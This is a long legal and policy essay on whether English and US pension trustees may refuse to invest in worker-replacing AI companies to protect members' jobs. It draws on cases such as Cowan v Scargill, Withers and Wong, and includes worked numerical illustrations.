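Megarry accepted that "benefit" has a very wide meaning. If all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral views who condemned alcohol, tobacco and armaments, they might rather accept a smaller return than take money from a source they considered evil. He expected such cases to be very rare, and he put a heavy burden of proof on anyone who relied on the exception. The miners' scheme did not qualify. Wanting to keep a job is different from finding it wrong to profit from an industry, though a member could both want to keep a job that AI threatens and find it wrong to profit from AI.

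The judgment gives trustees more freedom than its reputation suggests. Megarry thought it would be hard in practice to criticize trustees who avoid one investment and choose another that is just as good for the beneficiaries. He also said that trustees who decide on entirely wrong grounds are not liable if good reasons for the decision later appear. A trustee who turned down an AI company to save jobs might therefore escape liability if the shares were overpriced, but it would be reckless to count on that.

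A scheme's own rules can also affect what its trustees may do. In *Evans v London Co-operative Society Ltd* (1976), the court let a pension fund lend to the employer at less than the market rate because the scheme's rules allowed it. Megarry seems to have doubted that decision, but he did not have to decide what happens when a scheme's rules expressly give weight to jobs. Such a rule would now also have to comply with the 2005 regulations on members' best interests.

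### The Law Commission's two-part test

Lawyers have criticized the ruling ever since. *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* mentions critics who find no authority or doctrinal basis for it. The article summarizes Megarry as holding that financial return should be trustees' sole concern, a common reading that leaves out his exception.

The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, tried to settle the matter in 2014. Its summary, *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries*, first separates out factors that are financially material to an investment's performance. Trustees should take these into account even if they are also ethical or social. How a company treats its workers can be one of them. For example, an insurer that dismisses its experienced claims staff too early may pay fraudulent claims and lose customers, and a trustee who avoids its shares for that reason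 is making an ordinary investment judgment.

Trustees may also act on non-financial factors if two conditions hold:

- the trustees have sound grounds for believing that members feel the same way about the issue; and
- the decision does not expose the fund to a risk of "significant financial detriment".

The Law Commission's test is easier to satisfy than Megarry's exception, because trustees need only good reason to believe that members agree. They do not need the consent of every member, which no large scheme could get. Two Supreme Court justices approved the test in a 2020 case about local government pensions, but they referred to a "significant risk of financial detriment", whereas the Law Commission refers to a risk of significant detriment.

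The two versions could give different results. Suppose that excluding one company has a 60% chance of costing a fund 0.1% of its value. The exclusion passes the Law Commission's version because the loss is small, but it might fail the justices' version because the risk is significant. An exclusion with a 3% chance of costing 20% might fail the Law Commission's version and pass the justices'.

### Why charities have more freedom

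Charity trustees won broader discretion in 2022. Mr Justice Green (2022), in *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor*, approved two family charities' plan to exclude investments that did not fit the Paris climate agreement. The charities had about £64 million between them and worked to protect the environment and help people in need. Their investment manager estimated that the policy ruled out about 20% of the available investments, while the Charity Commission's lawyer said it ruled out more than half of publicly traded companies. The trustees admitted they could not say how much the policy might cost them, though they still aimed to beat inflation by 4% a year.

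Green held that charity trustees may exclude investments that they reasonably believe conflict with the charity's purposes. They must weigh how likely and how serious the conflict is against the likely financial effect of excluding them. If they do this properly and adopt a reasonable policy, they have done their duty, even if a court would have chosen differently. *Ethical investment by charity trustees*, an academic note on the case, concludes that this discretion is broader than lawyers had understood.

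Pension trustees cannot apply the ruling directly. An environmental charity that invests in oil may be financing the damage it exists to prevent, but a pension fund that invests in a claims-automation company is still serving its purpose of paying pensions, even if some members lose their jobs. A charity for the relief of unemployment would have a much better case for refusing the same shares. Green distinguished *Cowan* as a case about a trust to provide financial benefits to individuals. He thought Megarry's exception depended heavily on the beneficiaries in effect consenting to lower returns, and a charity has no beneficiaries who can consent. Still, his respect for a careful decision fits the general law of prudence, and pension trustees could reasonably copy the process by documenting a policy's purpose and possible cost.

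### Members who wanted their fund to sell

The next year, the Court of Appeal dealt with the opposite situation, in which members wanted to exclude an industry and the trustee did not. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two academics who belonged to the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), one of Britain's largest pension funds, objected that it had no plan to sell its fossil fuel investments. They tried to sue the directors of the scheme's trustee company on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative claim.

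This kind of claim generally requires a loss to the company. But if oil shares fall, the loss is to the pension fund, which the company only holds in trust. The High Court found no arguable case that the lack of a plan had caused the company immediate loss, according to HSF Kramer's *Court dismisses claims against trustee directors of the USS* (2022). The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on every ground on July 21, 2023, as Outer Temple's *Milestone Court of Appeal judgment published in McGaughey & Davies v USSL* reports.

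McGaughey (2025), in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims*, complains that he lost on procedure. He and Davies had argued that fossil fuels were a bad investment, citing evidence that renewable energy had earned more over ten years. He says the court never discussed it. He adds that the judges first asked about a different procedure, a claim by beneficiaries on behalf of the trust, at 3:46 p.m. the day before the hearing.

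He has a point about the evidence, but the court's objections went beyond procedure. It found no sign that the company had used its investment powers improperly, according to Climate Case Chart's *McGaughey & Davies v Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*. Nobody had suggested that the directors acted in bad faith or without proper advice. The court thought the members should have sued the company directly for breach of trust. Members can still bring that claim, though it looks hard to win.

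The members bringing the case also had a 2019 survey in which, McGaughey says, a large majority wanted the scheme to sell. The court gave it little weight because only a tiny proportion of active members had answered. The survey had been offered to show that the directors were serving their own ends, which is a different question from whether members share a concern. But a low response rate could still be a problem for trustees who hope to meet the Law Commission's first condition with a poll.

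The failed claim also cost the other members money. A spokesperson for USS (2023) regretted that the scheme had spent money meant for pensions on its defense.

A member who feared AI would find such a claim harder to bring. McGaughey and Davies could argue that fossil fuels would lose money. The claims handler fears that the AI company will succeed, and if it does, she would probably be suing her trustees over shares that had made her fund richer.

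### Trustees who refuse worker-replacing AI companies

English trustees who banned investment in these companies to protect members' jobs would be repeating the miners' plan. If they were following a union's instructions, they would lose in court for that reason alone. If they had decided independently, they would still have to justify the ban to retired members and explain how it would save anyone's job.

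They would do better to rely on the Law Commission's test and to keep the ban narrow. If the excluded companies make up a fraction w of the market and return d percentage points a year more than the rest, the ban lowers the fund's return by about w × d points a year. If they outperform by 10 points, a ban on claims-automation companies that make up 1% of the market lowers the return by 0.1 points, or £100,000 a year for a £100 million fund. A ban on an AI sector that makes up 30% of the market lowers it by 3 points, or £3 million a year. Trustees with good evidence of members' views could defend the smaller loss, but they could hardly call the larger one insignificant.

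As AI spreads, one of the two conditions therefore becomes easier to meet and the other harder. The more members lose their jobs, the easier it is to show that they share the concern. But AI companies will also tend to be larger and more profitable then, so refusing to own them will cost more. This means the test gives trustees the most freedom to refuse while job losses are still small.

### If most working members lose their jobs

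Megarry's argument from purpose would still apply if AI displaced workers on a large scale. The trust's purpose would still be to pay pensions, not to preserve employment, and members without wages would, if anything, need their pensions more. The word "normally" leaves a court some room for exceptions, and the UK government's 2026 draft guidance on members' future standard of living is relevant to how much. But Megarry gave no sign that a threat to an industry was enough. Trustees would also still be barred from carrying out someone else's policy, although they could avoid that problem by consulting members and deciding for themselves.

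The argument about retired miners and widows is more vulnerable. They could live without a coal industry, and many did. Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015, and the scheme still pays pensions. But a general collapse in employment might harm them too, because retired people rely on a state pension funded largely by workers' contributions, and on relatives who may have lost their wages. In the severe outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, they would also compete with AI-run firms for energy and land. Retired and working members would then have more interests in common, though the retired would still lose less from displacement and depend more on the fund. The trustees' duty to treat the two groups impartially would therefore count less clearly against a restriction that worked.

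Whether it would work is a separate matter, and greater harm does not make one fund more powerful. Take an economy of 30 million workers and a fund with 100,000 working members. Suppose the fund would have supplied 0.1% of the new money for AI, and that other investors replace four-fifths of whatever it withholds. Investment falls by 0.02%. Assume, generously, that job losses fall in proportion and that the fund's members are typical workers:

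| Jobs AI would eliminate | Members who would lose their jobs | Jobs saved if this fund refuses | Jobs saved if all pension funds refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 10,000 | 2 | 300 |
| 20 million | 66,667 | 13 | 2,000 |

The last column uses the 15% share from the earlier data center example. The harm in the second row is almost seven times as large as in the first, but the fund still prevents only one job loss in 5,000, so Megarry could give these trustees the same answer he gave Scargill.

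Acting together prevents 3% of the losses instead of 0.02%. A fund that provides scarce private capital for a project at its own members' workplace might also have an unusually direct effect. In either case the trustees could show a real benefit to working members, but would still need to show that providing it was a proper use of money held to pay pensions.

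## Union pension funds that invest in the replacement of their own members

In 2012, the public schools in Chelmsford, Massachusetts, dismissed their custodians and hired Aramark, a private services company, to do the work. Aramark then offered the custodians their old jobs at half the pay. The custodians' pension fund had invested in Aramark. David Webber, a law professor at Boston University, described the case in *Across the nation, public pension funds are investing workers out of their jobs*, a 2014 op-ed reprinted in The Press Democrat.

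BenefitsPRO's *How pension plans are killing pension plans* (2012), which summarizes a Businessweek investigation, reports that a custodian's pay would have fallen from $20 an hour to $8.75, whereas Webber gives a starting wage of $25. It also reports that the state pension trust had earned more than 15% on its private equity investments.

Funds for firefighters, teachers and prison guards have made similar investments in private firefighting companies, school contractors and private prisons. The Florida Retirement System paid $182 million for 96% of Edison Schools, which managed public schools for profit, according to Governing's *Florida Buys Up Edison*. Nearly half of the system's 850,000 members were current or retired school employees, according to *Edison Schools* from Teachers College, Columbia University. Edison had lost $354 million in twelve years, and its shares had fallen from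 $37 to as little as 14 cents, The Nation's *How Edison Survived* reports. Trustees could have rejected the investment on financial grounds, with little need to mention teachers' jobs.

Funds differed in how much they considered jobs. The chief investment officer of Louisiana's teachers' fund told Businessweek, "The only thing we look at is the security of the trust." CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, avoided private equity investments in companies that outsource government jobs, but made an exception for very profitable ones. The Massachusetts fund had no such policy, though it avoided tobacco companies and companies doing business in Iran or Sudan. These funds had broadly similar legal duties, so the law alone cannot explain these differences.

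### Webber's case for counting members' jobs

In *The Use and Abuse of Labor's Capital* (2014), Webber criticizes a "fund first" reading of the duty of loyalty, under which trustees consider what an investment earns for the fund and ignore any harm to members' jobs. The US Labor Department endorsed this reading in 2008 when it announced that the interests of the plan come first. Trustees of state and city funds also relied on this guidance, although it did not bind them. Webber proposes a "member first" reading that would let trustees consider both the fund's earnings and members' jobs.

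He starts with ERISA's "solely in the interest" clause, which names participants and beneficiaries but not the plan. He argues that the duty of loyalty exists to stop trustees from favoring themselves or outsiders, not to rank members' financial interests against each other.

The requirement to act for the exclusive purpose of "providing benefits" is a bigger obstacle. Webber answers that jobs matter even if "benefits" means only retirement benefits. Most public employees have a defined benefit plan, in which the employer promises a pension calculated by a formula, usually from salary and years of service. If the formula pays 2% of final salary for each year worked, a custodian who earns $50,000 and loses her job after 20 years will receive $20,000 a year in retirement. Another 20 years at the same salary would have raised that to $40,000. A better return on the fund does not make up the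 difference, because the formula does not include returns.

This argument fits the Supreme Court's reading of "benefits" as financial benefits. But the custodian's loss saves the fund money, since it now owes her half as much. A court could reply that trustees hold the money to pay the pensions members have earned, and have no duty to help them earn larger ones.

Webber wants trustees to consider members' interests only where those interests are connected to the fund's investments. Trustees would still have to diversify, invest prudently and treat members impartially. He also wants them to ask whether selling an investment would simply bring in "another, indifferent investor".

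In *Is Labor's Future in Labor's Capital?*, a debate with the sociologist Michael McCarthy, he cites two court decisions that give him some support. In *Brock v. Walton* (1986), a federal appeals court let a pension plan offer its members home loans at below-market rates. In *Bandt v. Board of Retirement* (2006), a California court let a county pension fund accept lower contributions from the employer to try to save jobs. Both courts allowed trustees to give members an economic benefit other than investment returns. But these trustees were dealing directly with their own members or the members' employer. Trustees who decline to buy an AI company's shares would find it much harder to show that any member benefited.

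Webber has also drafted a bill with congressional staff to amend ERISA. The bill, which he describes in *Wielding Labor's Capital*, would allow trustees to consider members' interest in the contributions that they and their employers pay into the plan. Trustees could, but would not have to, count the contributions they expect the plan to lose if an investment leads to layoffs. Webber thinks the bill is necessary mainly because people misunderstand the existing law.

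Pension trustees may have feared lawsuits more than they needed to. When Webber began attending trustees' meetings, most trustees told him that if they asked how an investment affected workers, their fund's lawyer would stop the meeting and say that even asking was a breach of duty. Yet the head of a large insurance firm told Webber that the firm had sold liability cover to pension trustees for decades without a single claim. The lack of claims could also mean that trustees were following their lawyers' advice.

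### Should labor give up on its pension funds?

In *Should Labor Abandon Its Capital?* (2022), Webber replies to critics on the left who doubt that a different reading of the law would change much. Benjamin Braun argues that retirement savings paid for the growth of the asset management industry, and that investors' demands for shareholder value then held down wages. Doug Henwood and Liza Featherstone would rather expand Social Security. Bob Farkas argues that trustees face enormous pressure to compete for returns because members' pensions depend on those returns. If Farkas is right, trustees would keep financing job cuts even if the law let them refuse.

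In his debate with Webber, McCarthy argues that companies cut labor costs because it is profitable, so investors who seek profit will tend to finance companies that do it. He cites a survey from around 1980 in which union leaders' interest in using pension money to create jobs gave way to the view that financial goals must come first. Webber replies that paying workers well can sometimes be more profitable, but accepts that cutting wages can also be profitable. That concession matters for AI because the companies in question make money by reducing the need for workers.

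Webber mainly criticizes Braun's research for treating all retirement savings as "labor's capital". Webber uses the term only for public pension funds and union funds, which usually have workers' representatives on their boards. 401(k) plans have no such representatives, so he would not expect them to do much for workers.

Larry Liu and Adam Goldstein found that shareholder proposals from public pension funds were associated with higher spending on wages and pensions at the companies that received them, but that share ownership alone was not. Ashwini Agrawal found that AFL-CIO funds were more likely to oppose directors of companies that employed members of the same union, particularly during disputes, and that this seemed to help the workers at shareholders' expense. Both studies suggest that pension funds can sometimes help workers by using their votes, though the first shows only a correlation.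 Neither gives much reason to think that selling shares would help workers.

Webber was hopeful in 2022 partly because he thought investors and regulators were moving away from a narrow focus on returns. But in 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing its shareholder-proposal rule, which suggests that regulators are moving back toward that focus. The change would also weaken a tool that Liu and Goldstein found to be associated with better pay.

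### Calvello asks a union fund about AI

In a 2026 opinion essay for Institutional Investor, Angelo Calvello, a consultant and police pension fund trustee, applies the same worry to AI. He asked the chief investment officer of a union pension fund whether he had decided not to invest in private equity and venture capital funds backing AI that replaces workers. Calvello asked only about future investments, because pension funds can rarely get out of existing ones without a penalty.

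Calvello describes an unnamed officer at a union pension fund who first worried about the fund's reputation. He did not want to explain to trustees why it held stakes in companies like Artisan, whose slogan is "Stop Hiring Humans", or Mechanize, whose stated goal is "to fully automate work". Then he said, "We're slitting our workers' throats with their own capital." As Calvello reports them, neither reaction concerned the law. The account is of one officer, in an essay written to persuade, so it is weak evidence of how union funds in general make these decisions.

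Calvello makes a moral claim and a financial one. The moral claim is that unions should not use workers' savings to finance a technology that their own leaders call a threat to workers, especially when a fund has formally adopted policies to support workers. Someone could accept this even if the fund's money did not affect how many jobs AI eliminated. Webber similarly thinks such investments insult members, who have paid into the fund.

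The financial claim is that fewer working members will mean fewer contributions and eventually a weaker fund. The benefits lawyer Samuel Krause raises a similar concern in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Long-Term Effects for Retirement Plans, Fiduciaries Unknown* (2026), mainly about multiemployer plans, which cover union members at many companies. Employers pay into these plans according to how much work the union contract covers, so a plan would receive less if AI did some of that work.

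But members who lose their jobs also stop earning new pension benefits, which reduces what the plan will have to pay. The plan is worse off mainly because it has fewer contributions to pay off any existing shortfall. It would lose those contributions whether or not it had invested in AI, unless refusing to invest kept members in work. Calvello's financial claim may support the investments he opposes, because trustees who expect AI to shrink their contributions might have a financial reason to buy AI companies' shares, which would probably rise if that happened.

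Calvello insists that he is not asking unions to accept lower returns. Trustees can legally avoid worker-replacing AI if it proves a poor investment, but if it proves a very good one, his moral claim will conflict with the members' pensions.

Unions have different interests in AI. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that construction unions are already benefiting from the data center boom while other unions seek protection for their members. An electricians' pension fund might create work for its members by financing a data center that later helps eliminate claims handlers' jobs. Calvello objects that construction usually lasts only a year or two and that a finished data center employs 20 to 50 people.

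In July 2026, the American Federation of Teachers adopted a resolution, *Fighting for Responsible Capital Stewardship to Benefit American Workers*, that says pension funds "should not finance their own destruction". It opposes knowingly investing in businesses that privatize public jobs or fight unions, and it counts job security among members' interests. The union mentions mass layoffs caused by AI as a risk to the economy, but it does not list automation among the business models that funds should avoid.

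### An illustration: $20 million in returns against $21 million in wages

A hypothetical pension fund has $10 billion and 50,000 members. Its trustees drop a plan to put 4% of its money into private funds backing AI that replaces workers. Those funds then earn 5 percentage points a year more than the investments the trustees chose instead, so the pension fund's overall return is 0.2 points lower. That costs it $20 million a year, or $400 per member.

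Now suppose that this decision saves the jobs of 300 members who each earn $70,000. Together they keep $21 million a year in wages, and the members as a group come out $1 million ahead. Whether the trustees appear to have helped or harmed their members depends on what the law lets them count:

| What the trustees count | Gain from saving 300 jobs | Lost return | Net result | Net result if no jobs are saved |
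|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment return only | $0 | $20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Return and contributions | $3.15 million | $20 million | −$16.85 million | −$20 million |
| Return and wages | $21 million | $20 million | +$1 million | −$20 million |

The first row uses the usual reading of the law, under which the $21 million doesn't count. The second uses Webber's draft bill and assumes that employers and workers together contribute 15% of pay. Even this overstates the benefit to the fund, because some contributions pay for new pension benefits. If two-thirds do, only $1.05 million is left to strengthen the fund. The bill would do little to justify the trustees' decision, which would show a net gain only if they could count the wages themselves, as they might under Webber's broader "member first" reading.

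Even then, members break even only if the decision saves at least 286 jobs. If other investors supply all the money the fund withholds, the decision saves no jobs and members lose $20 million. If others replace four-fifths of the money and the number of jobs saved falls in proportion, the decision saves 60 jobs and $4.2 million in wages, which leaves members $15.8 million worse off. Some of the workers would also have found other jobs. If all 300 could have earned $50,000 elsewhere, saving their jobs would be worth only $6 million.

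Saving 300 jobs is also a very generous assumption. In the earlier estimate for a fund with twice as many working members, refusing to invest in AI saved 2 to 13 of their jobs. A fund could expect a larger effect only if its money went to a company competing directly for its members' work, as Aramark did, and that company had trouble raising money elsewhere.

### Who pays when returns are lower

The $400 is an average, and in a defined benefit plan members may not lose anything at first. A formula fixes their pensions, so the employer, or taxpayers in the case of a public fund, has to make up any shortfall. Members can still end up paying part of it. Webber notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, public employees faced benefit cuts and had to contribute more to their pensions. In a union plan, employers who have to contribute more may offer smaller raises in the next contract.

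In a 401(k), each member bears the loss directly, because her retirement income depends on her account balance. The table shows how a return 0.2 percentage points lower would affect three members in one year. The balances and salaries are invented, except for the claims handler's.

| Member | Account balance | Salary | Lost return | Improvement in job security that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
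| Retired, aged 75 | $300,000 | None | $600 | None possible |
| Claims handler, aged 45 | $110,000 | $55,000 | $220 | 0.4 percentage points |
| New employee, aged 25 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $20 | 0.05 percentage points |

The last column is the lost return divided by the salary. The claims handler would break even if refusing to invest in AI lowered her chance of losing her job this year from 10% to 9.6%. The new employee would need a smaller reduction, though lower returns would cost him more over time. If returns stayed lower for 40 years, the money now in his account would grow to about 7% less than it otherwise would.

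In a defined benefit plan, the retired member's pension would probably be safe as long as the employer could pay it, so she would have less reason to object to a lower return. A mid-career worker could lose both her wages and, like the custodian with 20 years' service, half of her eventual pension.

AI seems to have hurt young people's job prospects most so far, and those nobody hires are in neither kind of plan. Calvello thinks trustees also have a duty to future members. A plan needs new members' contributions, but under ERISA someone who never gets the job is neither a participant nor a beneficiary.

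### Trading one group's pensions for another's wages

The main legal objection to counting wages is that trustees may not use one group's pension money to protect another group's pay. Megarry raised a similar concern about retired miners and widows in *Cowan*. The US Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Amax Coal* (1981) that trustees owe complete loyalty to members and beneficiaries. According to a legal briefing for CalPERS, the Court found this loyalty inconsistent with the give and take of collective bargaining.

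A union can accept lower raises in exchange for job security because bargaining is part of its role. Working members can often vote on the contract, though retired members usually cannot. If trustees made a similar bargain with the pension fund, they would impose it on people who had never agreed to it and had nothing to gain. In the illustration, 300 members keep $70,000 each while the other 49,700 bear nearly all of the $20 million cost. The members as a group come out slightly ahead, but the 300 do not compensate the others.

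Webber answers that the duty of impartiality already deals with conflicts like this. Trustees often make decisions that suit some members better than others. A riskier portfolio, for example, may suit a 25-year-old more than a 75-year-old. But both have an interest in the fund's return, and only the younger one has an interest in keeping a job. His answer is more convincing when protecting jobs costs the fund little.

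Funds have found cheaper ways to help workers. Some will finance construction only if the contractors pay fair wages. CalPERS now considers whether companies respect collective bargaining and workplace safety, according to Labor Notes' *It's Our Money*, and supporters defend this as good for returns. After Toys R Us went bankrupt, public pension funds in Washington State and Minnesota pressed its private equity owners, KKR and Bain, to pay severance to the dismissed workers, and the two firms eventually did.

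Before committing money to a private fund that backs AI, a union fund could similarly ask the manager to disclose which companies sell products meant to replace the union's members, and to support notice and severance for workers who lose their jobs. The manager might refuse, but asking would cost the retired members almost nothing.

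## New York City's pension funds: rescuing the city and selling fossil fuel shares

In a 1978 case, a court let the trustees of New York City's teachers' pension fund make a poor investment to protect the fund's future contributions, which is close to what Webber's draft bill would allow. The fund falls outside ERISA because it serves city employees. Decades later, members sued the same fund and two others for selling fossil fuel shares. They lost, but no court decided whether the sale was a breach of duty.

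### The teachers' fund and the city's bonds

In late 1975, New York City was about to run out of money, and officials told pension trustees that it would default on or soon after December 11 unless the city's pension funds helped. Five funds agreed to buy $2.53 billion of city bonds over about two and a half years, of which the Teachers' Retirement System would buy $860 million. Retired teachers sued their trustees, but a federal judge ruled for the trustees in *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (Conner, 1978).

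Conner accepted that these were bad bonds. They had a very low credit rating, and the funds paid full price for them when other buyers would have demanded a steep discount. City-related securities were set to rise from about 17% of the teachers' fund to 37%. He thought buying so many would have broken the traditional rules of prudence if the city had not been close to bankruptcy.

But the city supplied 62% of the fund's income, and the fund had only 40% of the assets it needed to pay what it owed to retired and working teachers. The chief actuary calculated that without the city's payments the reserves would run out in eight to ten years. The trustees expected a bankrupt city to spend its cash on bondholders and essential services such as hospitals and the police, and to stop paying into the fund.

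Buying the bonds was also less risky than it looked, because the $860 million was about what the city would pay into the fund over the same period. If the bonds had become worthless, the fund would have been about as well off as if the city had gone bankrupt immediately.

The trustees elected by the teachers first voted against the plan, despite pressure from the governor's office and City Hall. They got the fund's commitment reduced from $1 billion and made it conditional on federal help for the city and a new state law. That law expressly allowed trustees to consider whether buying the bonds would help the city keep contributing to the pension funds. It also required the city to cover the cost of any claims against the trustees.

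The retired teachers argued that the assets behind their pensions belonged to them alone. Conner replied that paying those pensions in full would use up nearly 90% of the fund and leave very little for 81,800 working members. The duty to treat members impartially, which had counted against the miners' plan in *Cowan*, therefore supported the trustees. Most of the retired teachers also needed the fund to last, since about 16,000 of the 25,000 could expect to live more than ten years.

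### Why the trustees won

A law firm's memorandum had warned the trustees that investing to protect jobs or the general public might breach their duty. It cited *Blankenship v. Boyle* (1971), in which the trustees of a pension fund for American mineworkers had bought shares in electricity companies and let the union vote many of them. They did so because the union wanted the companies to burn coal from unionized mines. The fund's income rose with the amount of coal union members dug, so the plan might have helped the fund too. The court still found a breach, because the trustees had acted mainly for the union.

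Conner distinguished the New York trustees by their purpose. They had considered the city "solely in its capacity as the major and indispensable contributor" to the fund, and one testified that possible teacher layoffs had not been a relevant consideration. They might have lost the case if they had bought the same bonds to save teachers' jobs.

They could also show that the fund's money mattered. They had looked for other lenders and agreed only once they were convinced there were none. Megarry could not see how the miners' restrictions would noticeably help anyone, but in New York the officials could name the date on which the city would default if the funds refused.

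### Could AI threaten a fund's contributions in the same way?

For a public fund, a fall in tax revenue would be more dangerous than the loss of working members. A city that taxes wages, shops and offices might lose much of its income while still owing the pensions its workers had earned. It might be unable to tax AI companies' profits if their owners lived elsewhere. An underfunded plan could then be in much the same position as the teachers' fund was in 1975.

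Refusing to invest in AI would still be a poor way to prevent this. The hypothetical $10 billion fund described earlier gave up $20 million a year by refusing. Suppose that its city contributes $500 million a year and that AI would eventually cut this by half. On the earlier estimate, one fund's refusal reduces total AI investment by 0.02%. If the loss of contributions shrinks in proportion, refusing saves the fund $50,000 a year. If all pension funds refused, this fund would save $7.5 million a year, still well below the $20 million it gave up. By contrast, the $860 million that the teachers' trustees risked was about equal to the amount they were trying to protect.

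*Withers* would be more useful to trustees once AI had begun to damage a city's finances. They could lend to a city whose tax revenue had collapsed, provided that the loan kept the city's pension contributions coming and nobody else would make it. They might even fund the loan with the gains on their AI shares. Conner stressed the "unique circumstances" of a fund whose survival was at stake, so a forecast that AI will erode the tax base over twenty years would probably not be enough to justify a loan. A state legislature could widen what trustees may consider, as New York's did in 1975, but it could not make refusing to invest any more effective.

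### The challenge to the fossil fuel sale

In January 2021, the boards of the teachers' fund and the New York City Employees' Retirement System voted to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The school board employees' fund soon did the same. The three funds sold about $4 billion of investments, or 2% to 3% of their assets.

Four members sued in May 2023: a subway train operator, a teacher, a school secretary and an occupational therapist. Americans for Fair Treatment joined them. Fortune (2023) described the group as a conservative nonprofit that helps public workers who want to leave their unions.

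They claimed that the trustees had been disloyal in selling the shares to fight climate change, and imprudent in not properly studying the cost. The S&P 500's energy companies had gained 58% in 2022, according to the complaint as summarized by ASPPA, an association of retirement plan professionals. The plaintiffs also argued that the sale went beyond even the Biden administration's rule on what ERISA fiduciaries may consider, but conceded that the rule does not cover city funds.

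The members' evidence about motive was quite strong. Their lawyers' brief, Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher's *Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2023), quotes Bill de Blasio, then mayor, describing the decision as "literally putting money where our mouth is when it comes to climate change". But the funds presented the decision as financial. According to the NYC Comptroller (2025), whose office manages the funds' investments, the trustees first reviewed how climate policy and the industry's decline might reduce the value of fossil fuel companies.

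The city's police and fire pension funds considered the same proposal and voted against it. According to the members' brief, their trustees had attended the same meeting and heard the same presentations as the other funds' trustees. Patrick Lynch, a police trustee, said afterwards that the trustees' views on social and political issues "cannot enter into the equation". Trustees with broadly the same duties reached opposite decisions, and no court has found that any of them broke the law.

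Judge Masley (2024), in *Wong v New York City Employees' Retirement Sys*, dismissed the case because the members lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They would receive the same pensions whether they won or lost. In March 2025, five judges of the Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously agreed (*Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys*, 2025). They added that investment decisions belong to "politically accountable trustees" and that courts should not take over that discretion. New York's highest court refused to hear a further appeal on October 21, 2025, which left the dismissal in place.

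Brad Lander, then the comptroller, called this "a clear and decisive victory". The victory was decisive for the funds, but it did not establish that trustees may sell shares to protect the climate or jobs.

### Why members with a guaranteed pension can rarely sue

Both New York courts relied on *Thole v. U. S. Bank N. A.*, a 5–4 US Supreme Court decision written by Justice Kavanaugh in 2020. James Thole and Sherry Smith, two retired members of the bank's pension plan, accused the plan's managers of investing its money in the bank's own mutual funds and charging excessive fees. They alleged that the plan lost about $750 million more in 2008 than a well-run plan would have.

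Thole was receiving $2,198.38 a month and Smith $42.26. Kavanaugh reasoned that they had no stake in the case because the outcome would not change these payments. Their employer had to make up any shortfall and would keep any surplus. A 401(k) member whose investments did badly, by contrast, would have had a loss to sue over.

Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that members have an interest in a plan's assets because those assets will pay their pensions. She wrote that under the majority's approach, members could not sue "until their pensions are on the verge of default". Kavanaugh pointed out that others, including the employer, watch over a plan. ERISA also lets the Labor Department and a plan's other fiduciaries sue.

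State courts do not have to follow federal rules on standing, but the New York judges reached the same result under state law. Masley said the state's financial regulator was another check because it can investigate a public fund's trustees and refer its findings to the attorney general. The members doubted that the attorney general would act, since her office advises a state pension fund that also planned to sell fossil fuel shares. Masley dismissed that doubt as speculative, but it is reasonable.

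Trustees of these funds therefore have more freedom in practice than the duty of loyalty suggests. A New York trustee who refused AI shares to protect members' jobs might breach that duty, but members probably could not sue her, or sue a trustee who bought the shares against their wishes. Some trustees will obey the duty anyway. The police and fire trustees refused to sell fossil fuel shares because they believed selling would breach it, even though their members probably would have had no standing to sue.

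Kavanaugh left open whether members might have standing if mismanagement greatly increased the risk that both the plan and the employer would fail. The New York members made a similar argument. They cited *Withers* as proof that the city had nearly gone bankrupt before, and noted that the employees' fund had only 78.1% of the assets it needed. The appeal judges found nothing to support the fear that the city would be unable to pay.

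That fear would be less speculative if AI had destroyed much of the city's tax revenue, so mass displacement might give members a right to sue that they now lack. They would still have to show that the trustees' own decisions had added to the danger, which would be especially hard if they were complaining about AI shares that had made the fund richer.

### Should public pension funds serve the wider public?

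In *The Singular Role of Public Pension Funds in Corporate Governance*, a 2026 *Texas Law Review* article, Fisch and Schwartz want the law to recognize this freedom openly. US public funds manage more than $6 trillion, and the usual theory treats them as intermediaries that must maximize financial value for their members. Fisch and Schwartz think this theory suits mutual funds, whose investors gain or lose with every decision, but not public funds, because members' pensions are fixed and the government that set up the fund can raise taxes to pay them.

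In their view, a public fund is an investor in its own right with public purposes, and its managers owe their duties to the fund. The managers could balance the interests of members, taxpayers, other public employees and local communities, and courts would defer to them much as they do to company directors. A fund could then finance low-income housing or sell its shares in gun manufacturers without having to describe the decision as a way to earn more. By the same reasoning, it could take into account the jobs and tax revenue that a city might lose to AI.

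The main objection is that politicians could use the money for their own ends. Fisch and Schwartz acknowledge that scholars have long made this argument, including the law professor Roberta Romano, who wrote in 1993 that public funds should be required to focus on maximizing value. They answer that politics makes these funds accountable, because voters can remove the officials who oversee them.

That answer seems too optimistic. Voters choose a mayor or comptroller for many reasons, and the cost of a bad investment may not appear until long after the officials who wanted it have left. Even in *Withers*, where the trustees behaved well, a government desperate for cash pressed pension funds to lend to it on terms no other investor would accept. Members are not fully protected either, since Fisch and Schwartz accept that current employees may have to contribute more to cover a shortfall.

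Political control would not necessarily favor workers either. A state that wanted to attract data centers could direct its pension fund to finance them, and under this theory the fund's managers would have good reason to comply. Fisch and Schwartz make a convincing case that taxpayers' interests should count, since taxpayers bear most of the investment risk. That might or might not lead a fund to put less money into AI, depending on who wins the elections.

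### Does selling shares affect the companies?

The New York members called the sale of fossil fuel shares "ineffectual", and good evidence supports this. When investors sell a company's shares, the price may have to fall to attract other buyers. A lower price raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, which may make some of its projects not worth pursuing.

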